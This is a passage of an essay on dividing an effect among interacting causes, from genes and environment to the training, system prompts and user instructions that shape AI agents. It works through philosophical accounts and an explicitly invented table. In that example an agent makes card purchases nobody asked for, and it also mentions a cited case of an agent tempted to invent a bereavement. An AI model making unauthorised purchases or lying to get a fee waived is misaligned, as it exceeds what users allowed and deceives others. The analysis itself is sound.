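# Dividing an effect among interacting causes, from genes and environment to the training and instructions of AI agents

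## What it means to divide an effect among causes

Dividing an effect among its causes means giving each cause a share, so that the shares add up to the whole. Courts do this when they split damages between two careless drivers, and psychologists and geneticists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over how much of a person's intelligence comes from genes and how much from upbringing. People now ask the same question about AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can take actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, as well as write. Suppose one company trained an agent, another configured it, and a user was giving it instructions when it did something nobody wanted. People want to know how much of what happened came from each.

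We can divide some effects among their causes. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men who lay bricks to build a wall. We can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. If one lays 300 and the other 200, the first built 60% of the wall and the second 40%.

The count works so well because neither man's output depends on the other's. Send the first man home and the wall has 200 bricks instead of 500, so he makes a difference of 300. Or start from an empty site and let him work alone: he makes a difference of 300 again. A little notation helps here. Write *y* for the outcome, with two digits after it, one for each man: 1 if he is at work and 0 if he is not. Then y00 = 0, y10 = 300, y01 = 200 and y11 = 500. Causes are *additive* when their joint effect equals the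 sum of their separate effects:

y11 − y00 = (y10 − y00) + (y01 − y00)

Moving everything to one side gives a quantity that is zero for additive causes:

y11 − y10 − y01 + y00 = 0

For the wall, this quantity is 500 − 300 − 200 + 0 = 0. When it is not zero, the causes *interact*, meaning the difference one of them makes depends on the state of the other. Lewontin writes that when the effects of genes and environment are additive, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. When causes interact, as when one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he thinks it is conceptually impossible to assign quantities to the causes of a single event.

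### The layers of an AI agent

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In *post-training*, they adjust the same weights further, using chosen examples and rewards, so that the model follows instructions but refuses some, and uses tools in a certain way. After training, an *operator*, the business or person who builds a product on the model, writes a *system prompt*, standing text that the model receives before the user's first message. The user then gives instructions in the conversation. The developer's training, the operator's system prompt and the user's instructions are the *layers* that shape what the agent does.

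The companies describe the arrangement in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published in January to set out the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models, Anthropic trains the model, operators mostly speak to it through the system prompt, and users speak in the conversation. Operators are often not watching while the conversation goes on. OpenAI revised its counterpart, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the new version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the company's account of who does what: OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models, developers direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the work inside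 both. (OpenAI's "developers" are the people whom Anthropic calls operators. They did not train anything.)

Outsiders can easily mistake one layer for another. Late in 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the text was not in the system prompt and that Anthropic confirmed using the document in training. The official version runs to over 35,000 tokens (word fragments), more than ten times the length of that model's published system prompt. Someone who had read the whole system prompt would therefore still have missed most of what Anthropic had written to steer the model. The layers also differ in how quickly they can change, since new training means a new version of the model, while a system prompt can be changed overnight. According to Lawfare, Anthropic publishes its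 system prompts, but other laboratories keep theirs private.

One person or company can also act in more than one layer. Someone can build an app and be its only user, and an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator for that conversation, because Anthropic assigns these roles by what someone does in the conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions system messages in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI controls two layers in those products, so "OpenAI's share" could mean the share of either layer or of both. The three layers are also not a full list. OpenAI names memory, custom instructions and monitoring as further parts of the product, and an agent reads web pages and files that none of these parties wrote.

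The official documents give fairly good reason to expect that the effects of training and instructions are not additive. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which no operator or user can override, from defaults, which hold until someone asks for something else. The model should refuse a user who asks for help with a bomb, but it should agree when a user asks it to make fun of him, even though its default is to avoid abuse. The user's instruction changes the outcome only in the second case, because OpenAI trained the model to treat the two requests differently. The effect of an instruction therefore depends on training, which is an interaction that OpenAI intends. Anthropic's arrangement is similar, with operators adjusting the model within Anthropic's limits and users adjusting it within the operator's.

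Companies sometimes move the line between rules and defaults. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version of the Spec with the previous one and found the order of authority basically unchanged, with one exception. The principle that the model should control the side effects of its actions had moved from the top level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the same change. The Spec describes intended behaviour, however, and a developer has much less control over a model's actual behaviour than over its training. OpenAI says that its models depart from the Spec because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, cannot cover every situation and may generalise in unintended ways.

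Lewontin distinguishes finding which of two alternative causes was at work from dividing an effect among causes that act together. A doctor faces the first kind of question when asking whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from the ordinary run of genes and surroundings. Such questions can have a clear answer. For example, a log can show whether an agent placed an order or an employee placed it by hand from the same account. But once it is clear that the agent placed the order, there is no further fact that the training caused it and the instruction did not, because both are at work every time a trained model responds to a user. The remaining problem is how to divide the effect between them.

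### Four invented numbers

The following example and its numbers are fictitious. A company gives its staff an agent that can buy office supplies with a stored card. The model's developer has two versions of the post-training, A and B. The operator's system prompt stays the same throughout. A user asks the agent to find out why a delivery of printer paper is late. The request is either plain or urgent, and the urgent version adds that the problem has to go away today, whatever it takes. Someone runs each of the four combinations of post-training and wording many times and records how often the agent makes a purchase nobody asked for.

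| | Plain instruction | Urgent instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Training A** | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| **Training B** | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The set-up is plausible. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) describe a wallet from which an agent can pay with the user's card once it has approval. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the October Spec includes a case in which a user tells the agent to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means available. The airline makes exceptions only for bereavement, but the agent may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. OpenAI evidently expects users to write "whatever it takes" and wants the agent to keep behaving as trained when they do. In the invented table, training A achieves this fairly well and training B does not.

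Let the first digit stand for training (0 for A, 1 for B) and the second for the instruction (0 for plain, 1 for urgent). Then y00 = 0.02, y10 = 0.05, y01 = 0.06 and y11 = 0.60, and the interaction is

0.60 − 0.05 − 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.51

Had the two causes been additive, training B with the urgent instruction would have come out at 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.09. It came out at 0.60. (These are differences in probability, and on another scale the interaction would have another size.)

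We can divide the total rise of 0.58, from 0.02 to 0.60, by changing one cause at a time. If we change the training first and keep the instruction plain, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05, so we attribute 0.03 to training. When we then make the instruction urgent, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60, so we attribute 0.55 to the instruction. The shares add up to 0.58, and training accounts for about 5% of the rise.

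If we reverse the order and add the urgent instruction first, it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.06, so its share is 0.04. Changing the training then raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.60, so its share is 0.54. These shares also add up to 0.58, but training now accounts for about 93% of the total.

Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers for the same agent, so a developer's lawyer and a user's lawyer could each pick one and defend it. The two figures for training differ by 0.54 − 0.03 = 0.51, and the two for the instruction differ by 0.55 − 0.04 = 0.51. Both differences equal the interaction, because (y11 − y01) − (y10 − y00) is the interaction with its terms in a different order. When causes are additive, as with the bricklayers, the difference is zero and the order of counting doesn't matter.

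Training doesn't have to be counted first just because it happened months before the user typed a word. A developer choosing between A and B knows that some users will write urgent instructions. Choosing B over A adds 0.54 for those users, however early the developer makes the choice, and 0.03 for users who write plainly.

Neither calculation accounts for the 0.02. A bricklayer can stay at home, but every agent has some training, so no agent can serve as a zero. Even the baseline here includes training A and a plain instruction. The table therefore supports only statements about the effect of training B compared with training A, and of an urgent instruction compared with a plain one.

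### Influence, repair and blame

People who ask for a division usually want it for something, and they want at least three different things.

Some people want to know whether the training or the instruction had more influence. In *Causal Comparisons*, the law professor Robert Strassfeld considered whether courts could apportion responsibility that way, and found several meanings in the statement that one cause was more important than another. The invented table shows how easily different meanings can lead to different answers. The urgent instruction adds slightly more than the change of training, both when each is taken alone (0.04 against 0.03) and when each is added to the other (0.55 against 0.54), so by these comparisons the two are nearly equal. Yet in either of the step-by-step divisions, whichever cause comes second looks more than ten times as important as the first. Even the near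 equality depends on how different B is from A and how urgent the message was, and there is no common unit for those.

Others want to know what to change. Lewontin held that, at least in human genetics, the purpose of analyzing causes is to guide changes to people's environment. For this purpose, the table is enough to show what each change would do. If the company now has training B and urgent users, going back to training A would cut the probability of an unwanted purchase from 0.60 to 0.06, and getting users to write plainly would cut it to 0.05. Either change alone would remove at least 90% of the problem. The two reductions, 0.54 and 0.55, add up to 1.09, which is more than the original 0.60, but this doesn't matter when deciding what to fix. The decision also depends on who can make each change and what it would take, which the table doesn't show. For example, the operator can't retrain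 the model but can rewrite the system prompt this afternoon.

*Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes basing partial responsibility for an outcome on partial causal contribution, which would make a division of causes very valuable if one could get it. But blame depends on more than a causal share. The legal philosopher Michael Moore explains in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) that tort and contract law make people liable only for harms they caused by breaching a duty. A user who writes that something is urgent has probably breached no duty and may deserve no blame, even though the urgent wording added 0.55. Commitments and agreements between the parties also matter, and the ones here don't depend on how large a difference anyone made. Anthropic calls itself ultimately responsible for Claude, and operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate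 use on their own platforms.

Someone judging a claim about an agent's conduct can therefore start by settling what the claim is for, and whether it concerns what a cause contributed or what difference it made compared with a stated alternative. The next step is to test whether the causes interact, since the effect is easy to divide if they don't. If the claim rests on a share of variance, a fraction of the variation across some set of cases, that figure needs careful reading. Experiments that combine several trainings with several instructions can supply real numbers for a table like the one above. Splitting the joint 0.51 by a sharing rule, a convention for dividing what the causes produce only together, is worth considering only after these steps. Company accounts of real incidents come next, because they seldom include all four cells. The last step is to report each layer's influence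 in a form that doesn't need shares.

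## Choosing between contribution and difference

In the printer-paper example, the developer's lawyer and the user's lawyer both had their arithmetic right. They could still disagree because "how much was due to the training?" can mean either how much of the effect the training supplied or how much the effect would have changed with some other training. Both readings give the same number for Lewontin's two bricklayers, but for an AI agent they are different questions, and the first usually has no answer.

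### Lewontin's argument about single events

Lewontin starts from the fact that every organism develops from its genes in a particular sequence of environments, so nobody's height comes from genes alone or environment alone. His other premise is that we can assign quantities to the causes of a single event only if those causes are completely independent. Genes and environment are not independent, because what the genes do depends on the environment. He concludes that we can't say how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes, or what proportions of a plant's height are due to fertiliser and to water.

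The argument depends mostly on the premise about independence, which Lewontin supports mainly with examples. He writes that for the man with the mortar and the man with the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. That seems right. Suppose the finished wall has 500 bricks, and loose bricks don't count as a wall. Then mortar alone, bricks alone, and neither all give 0, while both together give 500. The interaction is 500 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 500, which is the whole wall.

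But this building site differs from the one with two bricklayers in two ways. The two bricklayers don't affect each other's output, and one man or the other laid each brick. Lewontin's argument requires that the lack of independence is why the count fails, but a small change to his example suggests that it isn't. If the two bricklayers race each other, they lay 350 and 250 bricks instead of the 300 and 200 they would lay alone. Now they interact, since 600 − 300 − 200 + 0 = 100, but we can still count 350 bricks from the first man and 250 from the second.

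That count gives each man's contribution, but not the difference he made. Without the first man the wall would have had 200 bricks instead of 600, so he made a difference of 400. The second man likewise made a difference of 300. The contributions add up to the 600 bricks in the wall, but the differences add up to 700. So Lewontin's conclusion about height can stand, but an effect can be divided into contributions even if its causes aren't completely independent, as long as each part of it comes from one cause.

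### Sober's two questions

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, a paper that first came out in 1988, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics has an answer. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses and the distance between them, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. Each force produces a definite acceleration, and the two accelerations add up to the actual one. If gravity supplies 6 metres per second squared and electricity supplies 4 in the same direction, gravity contributes 60% of the total. (The shares look odd when the forces oppose each other. Six down and four up make two down, of which gravity contributes 300% and electricity −200%, but even these sum to 100%.)

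Sober calls a question *local* when facts about the single case are enough to settle it. The question about the particle's acceleration is local because we can answer it from facts about this particle and the forces on it, without knowing what other particles are doing.

He contrasts this with the question of whether Jane's height is due more to her genes or to her environment. No law gives the number of inches due to her genes, with a second law giving the inches to add for her food. Neither her genes nor her environment would have produced any height without the other, so neither made a separate contribution. We can still ask which made more difference, meaning whether Jane's height would have changed more with different genes or with a different upbringing.

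Crossing the two questions with the two examples gives four cells:

| | How much did each cause contribute? | Which cause made more difference? |
|---|---|---|
| **Gravity and electricity** | Answerable, and locally | Answerable, but not locally |
| **Genes and environment** | Not answerable | Answerable, but not locally |

The right-hand column depends on a counterfactual test, a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. We imagine Jane with the same genes in another environment, then with other genes in the same environment, and ask which difference would have changed her height more. The answer depends on the alternatives we choose. We could compare Jane's upbringing with her neighbour's or with a childhood in a famine, and her genes with her sister's or with a stranger's. No fact about Jane determines which alternatives to use, so they have to come from outside the case. Biologists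 usually take them from the rest of a population, which is how they came to use the analysis of variance in place of the question about Jane. Sober accepts that a vague alternative makes the size of the cause vague as well.

The same holds in physics, although people rarely notice. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, compares the Earth's gravity with no gravity and then with the Moon's. It makes a smaller difference in the second comparison. People usually tacitly compare with no gravity, and for forces that simply add, the difference from zero equals the contribution, so the two questions are easy to confuse.

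### Mill's composition of causes

Additivity may seem to explain the contrast between the particle and Jane. In the 1840s John Stuart Mill called the additive case the *composition of causes*. He modeled it on mechanics and contrasted it with chemistry, where a compound such as water has properties that neither of its ingredients has. Forces compose in Mill's sense, but genes and environments often don't.

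Sober thinks this is less central than it looks, because additive causes can still leave us without a local answer. In a fictional example from Northcott, a cheap strain of corn grows to 75 cm with the weakest fertiliser. Switching to the expensive strain adds 10 cm whatever the fertiliser, and switching to the best fertiliser adds 60 cm whatever the strain. With both changes the plant reaches 145 cm. The interaction is 145 − 85 − 135 + 75 = 0, so the causes are additive.

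We can therefore credit 10 cm of the 70 cm rise to the strain and 60 cm to the fertiliser, whichever we count first. But this leaves the first 75 cm undivided, because corn needs both genes and an environment to grow. Nothing about the tall plant requires us to compare it with the 75 cm plant, either. If the cheap strain were one that barely grows, the total rise would be larger, and much more of it would go to the strain.

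Additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for dividing a whole effect, since the racing bricklayers' contributions are easy to count although the bricklayers interact, and the corn's height can't be divided into contributions although its causes are additive. Locality matters more, that is, whether each part of the effect can be traced, from the facts of the one case, to a single cause. Additivity determines only whether the separate differences sum to the joint one, once someone has fixed the alternatives.

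### Northcott's single formula

Sober concluded that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways. Northcott disagrees and offers one formula for all of them. The *efficacy* of a cause is the amount of effect with the cause minus the amount of effect with some baseline in its place:

efficacy of C = E(C & W) − E(C₀ & W₀)

Here E is the amount of effect, C is the cause, C₀ is the baseline and W stands for the background conditions, which should stay as constant as possible. W₀ has its own subscript because replacing C can also change these conditions. The baseline can be the absence of the cause or a specific alternative.

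Suppose the baseline for the 145 cm plant is the absence of each cause. For the environment, Northcott suggests being marooned in interstellar space, where the plant would die at once, so the environment's efficacy is 145 − 0 = 145 cm. The efficacy of genes is also 145 − 0 = 145 cm. One might object that these add up to 290 cm and that each cause should get half. Northcott replies that the efficacy of both together is also 145 cm, so no cause is assigned more than the total. This removes the paradox, but the efficacies are then no longer shares of the plant's height.

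The two causes can be ranked when each is compared with specific alternatives. The best fertiliser made a difference of 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilisers in the table, while the expensive strain made a difference of 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains. This ranking is useful, but it applies only to these contrasts. Northcott points out that a wider choice of strains and a narrower choice of fertilisers could have reversed it.

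He handles an example of Sober's in the same way. Sherlock Holmes shoots his enemy Moriarty dead, and Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. If Moriarty's death counts as 1 and his survival as 0, the efficacy of Holmes's shot is 1 − 0 = 1 compared with nobody firing, but 1 − 1 = 0 compared with Watson firing instead. People who disagree about how important the shot was may just have different baselines in mind.

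Northcott's differences need not add up to the joint difference, even when every contrast is clear. Suppose a farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, which yield 4 units. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6 and a new strain would raise it to 8, so if she can afford only one, she should buy the strain. Buying both would lower the yield to 2. The separate differences are therefore +2 and +4, but the joint difference is −2. The farmer can still make a good decision without dividing that −2 between the two purchases.

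Northcott and Sober also disagree about whether the magnitude of causation is local. Sober held that it need not be, even if causation itself is. Northcott answers that the second plant we measure is only a stand-in for what the first plant would have done, which is arguably a fact about the first plant. The disagreement makes little difference to someone judging a claim about an agent, because on either view the speaker has to name the alternative and the evidence has to come from outside the event itself. An agent allows a better stand-in than a second plant, because anyone with access to the weights can run the same model again on a different message.

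### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers think we can get more than a comparison with stated alternatives. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) try to measure how much each person's action contributed to an outcome that nobody can split into parts. They eventually want to address the distribution of punishments and rewards. A ranking wouldn't be enough for that, because they need to know *how much* more one person contributed than another. So they build a measure whose values sum to 1.

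Braham and van Hees begin with a test from legal theory called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actions that all took place and that together were enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. An action is either needed in a given set or not, so they get degrees of causation by counting the sets in which it was needed.

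One of their examples is a committee of five. A proposal passes if member 1 votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it. Member 1 is needed in 11 sets, which are member 1 alone, with any one of the others (4 sets) and with any two of the others (6 sets). Each of the other members is needed in 3 sets, the groups of exactly three that include that member but not member 1. The total is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23, so member 1 gets 11/23 of the causal contribution and each of the others gets 3/23.

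These shares sum to the whole only because the last step divides by the total. The step before it also involves a choice. Many legal theorists count only minimal sets, in which every member is needed. That rule gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and the others 3/13 each. Braham and van Hees reject this result as unreasonable, since member 1 could have passed the proposal alone, and they change the rule. Their reason is good, but member 1's share went from 8% to 48% because of a judgement about which answer looked right.

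The measure gives less help with an AI agent. Suppose, to simplify, that the agent makes the unwanted purchase if and only if it has training B and an urgent message. Then there is one sufficient set with two members, both needed, and each gets half. The man with the mortar and the man with the bricks would get half each too. Add the operator's system prompt to the list, on the assumption that the agent wouldn't have bought anything without it, and everyone's share falls to a third. The developer's share has gone down although nobody has learned anything new about the training. (The simplification is also a large one, because Braham and van Hees deliberately set aside causes that only raise a probability, and training B with an urgent message leads to a purchase in 60% of runs.)

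Braham and van Hees discuss a related problem. Three firms each dump a different toxin in a river, and any one toxin would have killed all the fish, so each firm is assigned a third of the effect. Then one firm takes over another's business and dumps both toxins. Counting by firm now assigns half to each of the two remaining firms, although the river contains the same toxins as before. Braham and van Hees think the larger firm should get two thirds, and they extend their measure to count separate actions instead of parties. A company that trains a model and also writes the system prompt for its own product could likewise be counted as one party or for two separate actions.

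### Necessity, sufficiency and other measures

Most other accounts of degrees don't offer shares. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, survey them and sort the main ones into two groups. Accounts in the first group, where they place Northcott's, measure how close a cause came to being necessary, and those in the second measure how close it came to being sufficient. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, and Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, belong to the second group. Kaiserman denies that one thing can be more of a cause than another, but holds that several causes can contribute to different extents to an effect they produce together, and he analyses those extents in terms of probability.

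The two groups can rank the same causes in opposite orders. In the survey's example, lightning starts a forest fire. Oxygen is more necessary than lightning, since the fire couldn't burn without oxygen, while a careless smoker might well have started it without lightning. But lightning is much closer to being sufficient, because forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

Something similar can happen with the office-supply agent. Suppose the developer has released only training B, and one request in a hundred is urgent. The probability of an unwanted purchase is then 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 0.06, across all requests to an agent with training B, and 0.60 among urgent requests. The urgent message is therefore much closer to being sufficient for an unwanted purchase than the training is, but the two are almost equally close to being necessary, since changing either one would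 remove most of the risk. The urgent message scores higher on sufficiency because such messages are rare, which depends on what other users send.

Neither measure's numbers have to add up to a particular total. Someone could divide each number by the sum of them all and call the results shares, as Braham and van Hees do with their counts, but closeness to necessity or sufficiency is not itself a reason to do that.

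The survey also covers quite different measures. Michael Moore, as Baron and colleagues summarise him, ranks causes by how close they are in time to the effect, which would always put the user ahead of the developer, whatever either of them did. The measure attributed to Huzeyfe Demirtas, who argues that causation comes in degrees, is based on how much of a conserved quantity, such as energy, passes from cause to effect. Amounts of energy add up, so this measure could even yield shares in a case about colliding billiard balls, but nothing comparable passes from a training run to a purchase order.

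Carolina Sartorio (2019), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that causation only appears to come in degrees. She discusses war, where some theorists say that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. Her main argument, summarised in Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, is that if contributions had sizes, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them, and these conflict. For example, two assassins might fire at the same moment. In one version either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other it took both. Each assassin contributed more in the first version if we measure how close each shot came to being sufficient for the death, but more in the second if we measure how close it came to being necessary. She sees no general way to settle which measure is correct.

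Baron and colleagues extend the criticism with their own paper as the example. Suppose one author had the guiding idea and did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on tasks anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. To say which of them contributed more, we have to say more of what, and "more causing" doesn't answer that. Baron and colleagues recommend using the underlying quantity directly. If closeness to necessity is what makes a ringleader more culpable than his followers, we can cite that and leave out degrees of causation. Where an effect has parts, as in the bricklayers example, we can say that someone caused *more of it*. For instance, one person's waste might add ten litres of poison to a lake and another's a drop.

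Baron and colleagues also argue that no overall ranking could combine all these measures, using a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. A method for combining several rankings into one should work for any set of rankings, put x above y when every ranking does, decide between x and y without considering a third option, and not simply copy one of the rankings. Arrow showed that, in general, no method can do all of this. If each measure of causation is treated as a voter, then no acceptable method can combine their rankings. Leaving some pairs of causes unranked would avoid this problem, but Baron and colleagues reply that a scale with gaps couldn't settle who is more responsible, which is what people want it for. That seems a fair reply to anyone who wants a single scale, but it doesn't affect comparisons on one named measure.

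Joshua Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, answered Sartorio before that paper appeared. In the most recent defence, *Degrees of Token Causality* ("token" causation is causation in a single case), Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) go further, accepting that the measures conflict but denying that this matters. They rely partly on psychology. Baron and colleagues had suggested, citing experiments by Kevin O'Neill and others, that people who rate something as a middling cause may only be unsure whether it was a cause at all. Illari and colleagues read the same experiments differently, because some participants were completely confident that a factor was a *weak* cause. Their reading seems better supported. They also argue that scientists often face dozens of causes at once and need some way to decide which deserve attention.

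Yet the psychological results are poor support for dividing an effect into shares. If winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as the stronger cause because it was less likely, although both were equally necessary. If either would have been enough and both occurred, people rate the heads as the stronger cause instead. A manager who feels that an incident was "mostly the user's doing" could likewise be responding to how unusual the user's message was. Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. They cite a 2017 essay by Sara Bernstein for reasons to doubt that link, whereas Baron and colleagues quote the same essay as calling an adequate theory of degrees of causation essential to understanding responsibility. Both readings can be right, because understanding responsibility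 could require a theory that doesn't exist.

Of these proposals, only the one by Braham and van Hees is designed to give shares that always sum to the whole. The other measures give at best a ranking that holds for one measure or one contrast, and Baron and colleagues argue that even an overall ranking is impossible. The dispute is about single events, though, and Baron and colleagues find it plausible that causes can be stronger or weaker *in general*, as smoking may be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in some population. The office-supply table describes many runs of each combination, so even critics of degrees of causation can accept what it implies about how strongly each change affects the agent.

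### The two questions for one purchase

Suppose the agent, with training B and an urgent message, buys two boxes of paper that nobody ordered. Some parts of the purchase may have come from only the training or only the message. For example, if the user's message named a brand and the agent bought that brand, we could trace the name to the message in the log. But the decision to buy can't be divided this way, because the model produced all of it by applying its weights to the message. The question of how much the training contributed to that decision therefore has no answer.

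How much difference did the training make? This has an answer as soon as someone says what the training is to be compared with, and the same goes for the message. The actual combination leads to a purchase with probability 0.60, and each row changes one thing about it:

| Actual cause | Compared with | Probability otherwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training B | Training A | 0.06 | 0.54 |
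| Training B | No training at all | 0 | 0.60 |
| Urgent message | Plain message | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Urgent message | No message | 0 | 0.60 |
| Urgent message | Urgent message with "ask me before you buy anything" | Not measured | Unknown |

The two rows that end in 0.60 are like Northcott's interstellar corn example. A model with untrained weights produces gibberish and buys nothing, and an agent that receives no message doesn't start. The developer and the user can each correctly say that nothing would have happened without the other. Comparing each cause with its absence shows that both were necessary, but not which made the larger difference. Mixing the baselines is worse, because the result then depends on how drastic each alternative is. If the developer compares the message with no message and the training with version A, the user seems to have made the larger difference (0.60 against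 0.54), but only because removing the message is a more drastic change than using another version of the training.

An investigator may care most about the last row, but the original four numbers aren't enough to fill it in. Someone would have to run the agent with that message. New runs would also be needed to test other versions of the training, such as an older release, or the same post-training without the examples that taught the model to use a stored card. "Safer training" is too vague to test, because there are many ways to train a model to be safer and they may affect purchases differently.

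The table gives differences in probability, so it doesn't establish whether the agent would still have bought the paper on this occasion if the user had written plainly. Out of 100 runs with training B and the urgent message, 60 would end in a purchase. With the plain message, about 5 would, so at most 5 of the 60 purchases would have happened anyway and at least 55 would not. With training A and the urgent message, about 6 would, so at least 54 of the 60 would not have happened without training B. If there is a fact about what each run would have done otherwise, the chance that this purchase depended on the urgent wording is at least 92%, and the chance that it depended on training B is at least 90%. These add up to more than 100% because most of the purchases depended on both.

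The background also has to stay fixed: the system prompt, the stored card, the late delivery and whatever web pages the agent read. This is difficult when the alternative is another version of the training, because an operator given an agent with training A might have written a different system prompt for it, perhaps with fewer warnings. Measuring the effect of the training itself requires keeping the prompt as it was, while predicting what would have happened if the developer had released A requires letting the prompt change too. Northcott's formula allows both comparisons, but they can give different numbers.

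The best alternative to compare against depends on how the answer will be used. Northcott's farmer compares her plants with the ones she could buy, and a similar rule works well for agents. If the developer had both A and B available and picked B, A is the natural comparison. For the user's message, the natural comparison is one that asks for the same help without "whatever it takes". An alternative that nobody could have chosen is a poor basis for advice or criticism.

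A complete version of the question is therefore how much more likely the agent is to buy something without being asked with training B than with training A, given this system prompt, this card, this late delivery and a user who writes urgently. The probability is 0.54 higher with training B.

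## Testing whether causes interact

Measuring the interaction between training and wording requires running the agent in every cell of the table, because a single purchase, however detailed its log, comes from only one cell.

A *crossed design* is an experiment that combines every version of one cause with every version of another. *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate* (Tabery, 2007) describes an early example from Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. In 1923, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher and his co-author Mackenzie reported on a trial there that grew different varieties of potato with different manures. They added the average effect of each variety to the average effect of each manure, and tested whether the actual yields differed from these sums by more than chance would explain. They estimated chance variation by comparing plots that had received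 identical treatment. The yields did not differ from the sums by more than this, and Fisher concluded that he had no evidence of interaction.

### Filling every cell

Someone testing the office-supply agent in the same way would first define "a purchase nobody asked for" precisely enough that two people reading the same log would count the same purchases, and would use that definition in every cell. The tester would then choose the versions of each cause, here the two trainings and the exact text of the plain and the urgent request, and keep everything else the same.

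The tester also has to assign the versions, so that training and wording vary independently. In records of ordinary use, they seldom do. If the departments that received the agent with training B also have tight deadlines, training B and urgent requests will occur together, and a comparison between departments will mix their effects. Fisher described this problem in a 1933 letter, noting that if people born with browner skin also spend more time in the sun, removing the inborn difference would also remove some of the difference in exposure. Causes can be correlated whether or not they interact.

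Testers need to measure every combination of causes, including those that look unnecessary. If they changed only one cause at a time, they would see the small rises to 0.05 and 0.06 but miss the 0.60 that the causes produce together.

Repeated runs in each cell show how precise the answer is. With *n* runs per cell, the standard error of the interaction, which measures how far chance would typically move the estimate, is

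√( [y00(1 − y00) + y10(1 − y10) + y01(1 − y01) + y11(1 − y11)] / n )

For the invented table, with 100 runs per cell, the standard error is 0.06. The 95% interval for the estimate of 0.51 is about 0.39 to 0.63, so chance is a very poor explanation for the interaction. But these runs test only one urgent message. To support a claim about urgent messages in general, we would need to test several wordings and include the variation between them in the uncertainty.

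### Fruit flies at two temperatures

Ten years after the potato paper, the zoologist Lancelot Hogben sent Fisher a table that did show an interaction. The numbers came from experiments on a mutation called bar, which reduces the number of facets in a fruit fly's eye. Krafka (1919), in *The Effect of Temperature upon Facet Number in the Bar-Eyed Mutant*, reared several bar-eyed strains at constant temperatures between 15 and 31 °C and counted the facets under a microscope. He took trouble over the background conditions. All the parent flies lived at 27 °C and all the larvae ate sterilised banana, and when he found that some parts of an incubator were as much as 3 degrees warmer than others, he fitted a desk fan to stir the air. Hogben used two of the strains, called low-bar and ultra-bar, and two of the temperatures:

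| Average number of facets | 15 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-bar** | 189 | 74 |
| **Ultra-bar** | 52 | 25 |

Raising the temperature by ten degrees reduced the number of facets by 115 in the low-bar flies and by 27 in the ultra-bar flies. The interaction is the difference between these reductions, (189 − 74) − (52 − 25) = 88 facets.

In lectures he published the same year, Hogben compared a low-bar fly from the cool incubator with an ultra-bar fly from the warm one. They differ by 164 facets on these figures. If we change the strain first, at 15 °C, heredity accounts for 137 of the 164 and temperature for 27. If we change the temperature first, heredity accounts for 49 and temperature for 115. Hogben concluded that the question of how much each contributed has no definite meaning. The developer's lawyer and the user's lawyer have the same kind of disagreement.

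Fisher at first thought Hogben was asking about correlation between causes, which is why he wrote about sunburn. Hogben replied that correlation was irrelevant, because in his example equal numbers of each strain lived at each temperature. He was worried that there were several equally good ways to remove a cause. For example, keeping every fly at 15 °C and keeping every fly at 25 °C both make the temperature uniform, but they leave different amounts of variation.

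### Rats in three kinds of cage

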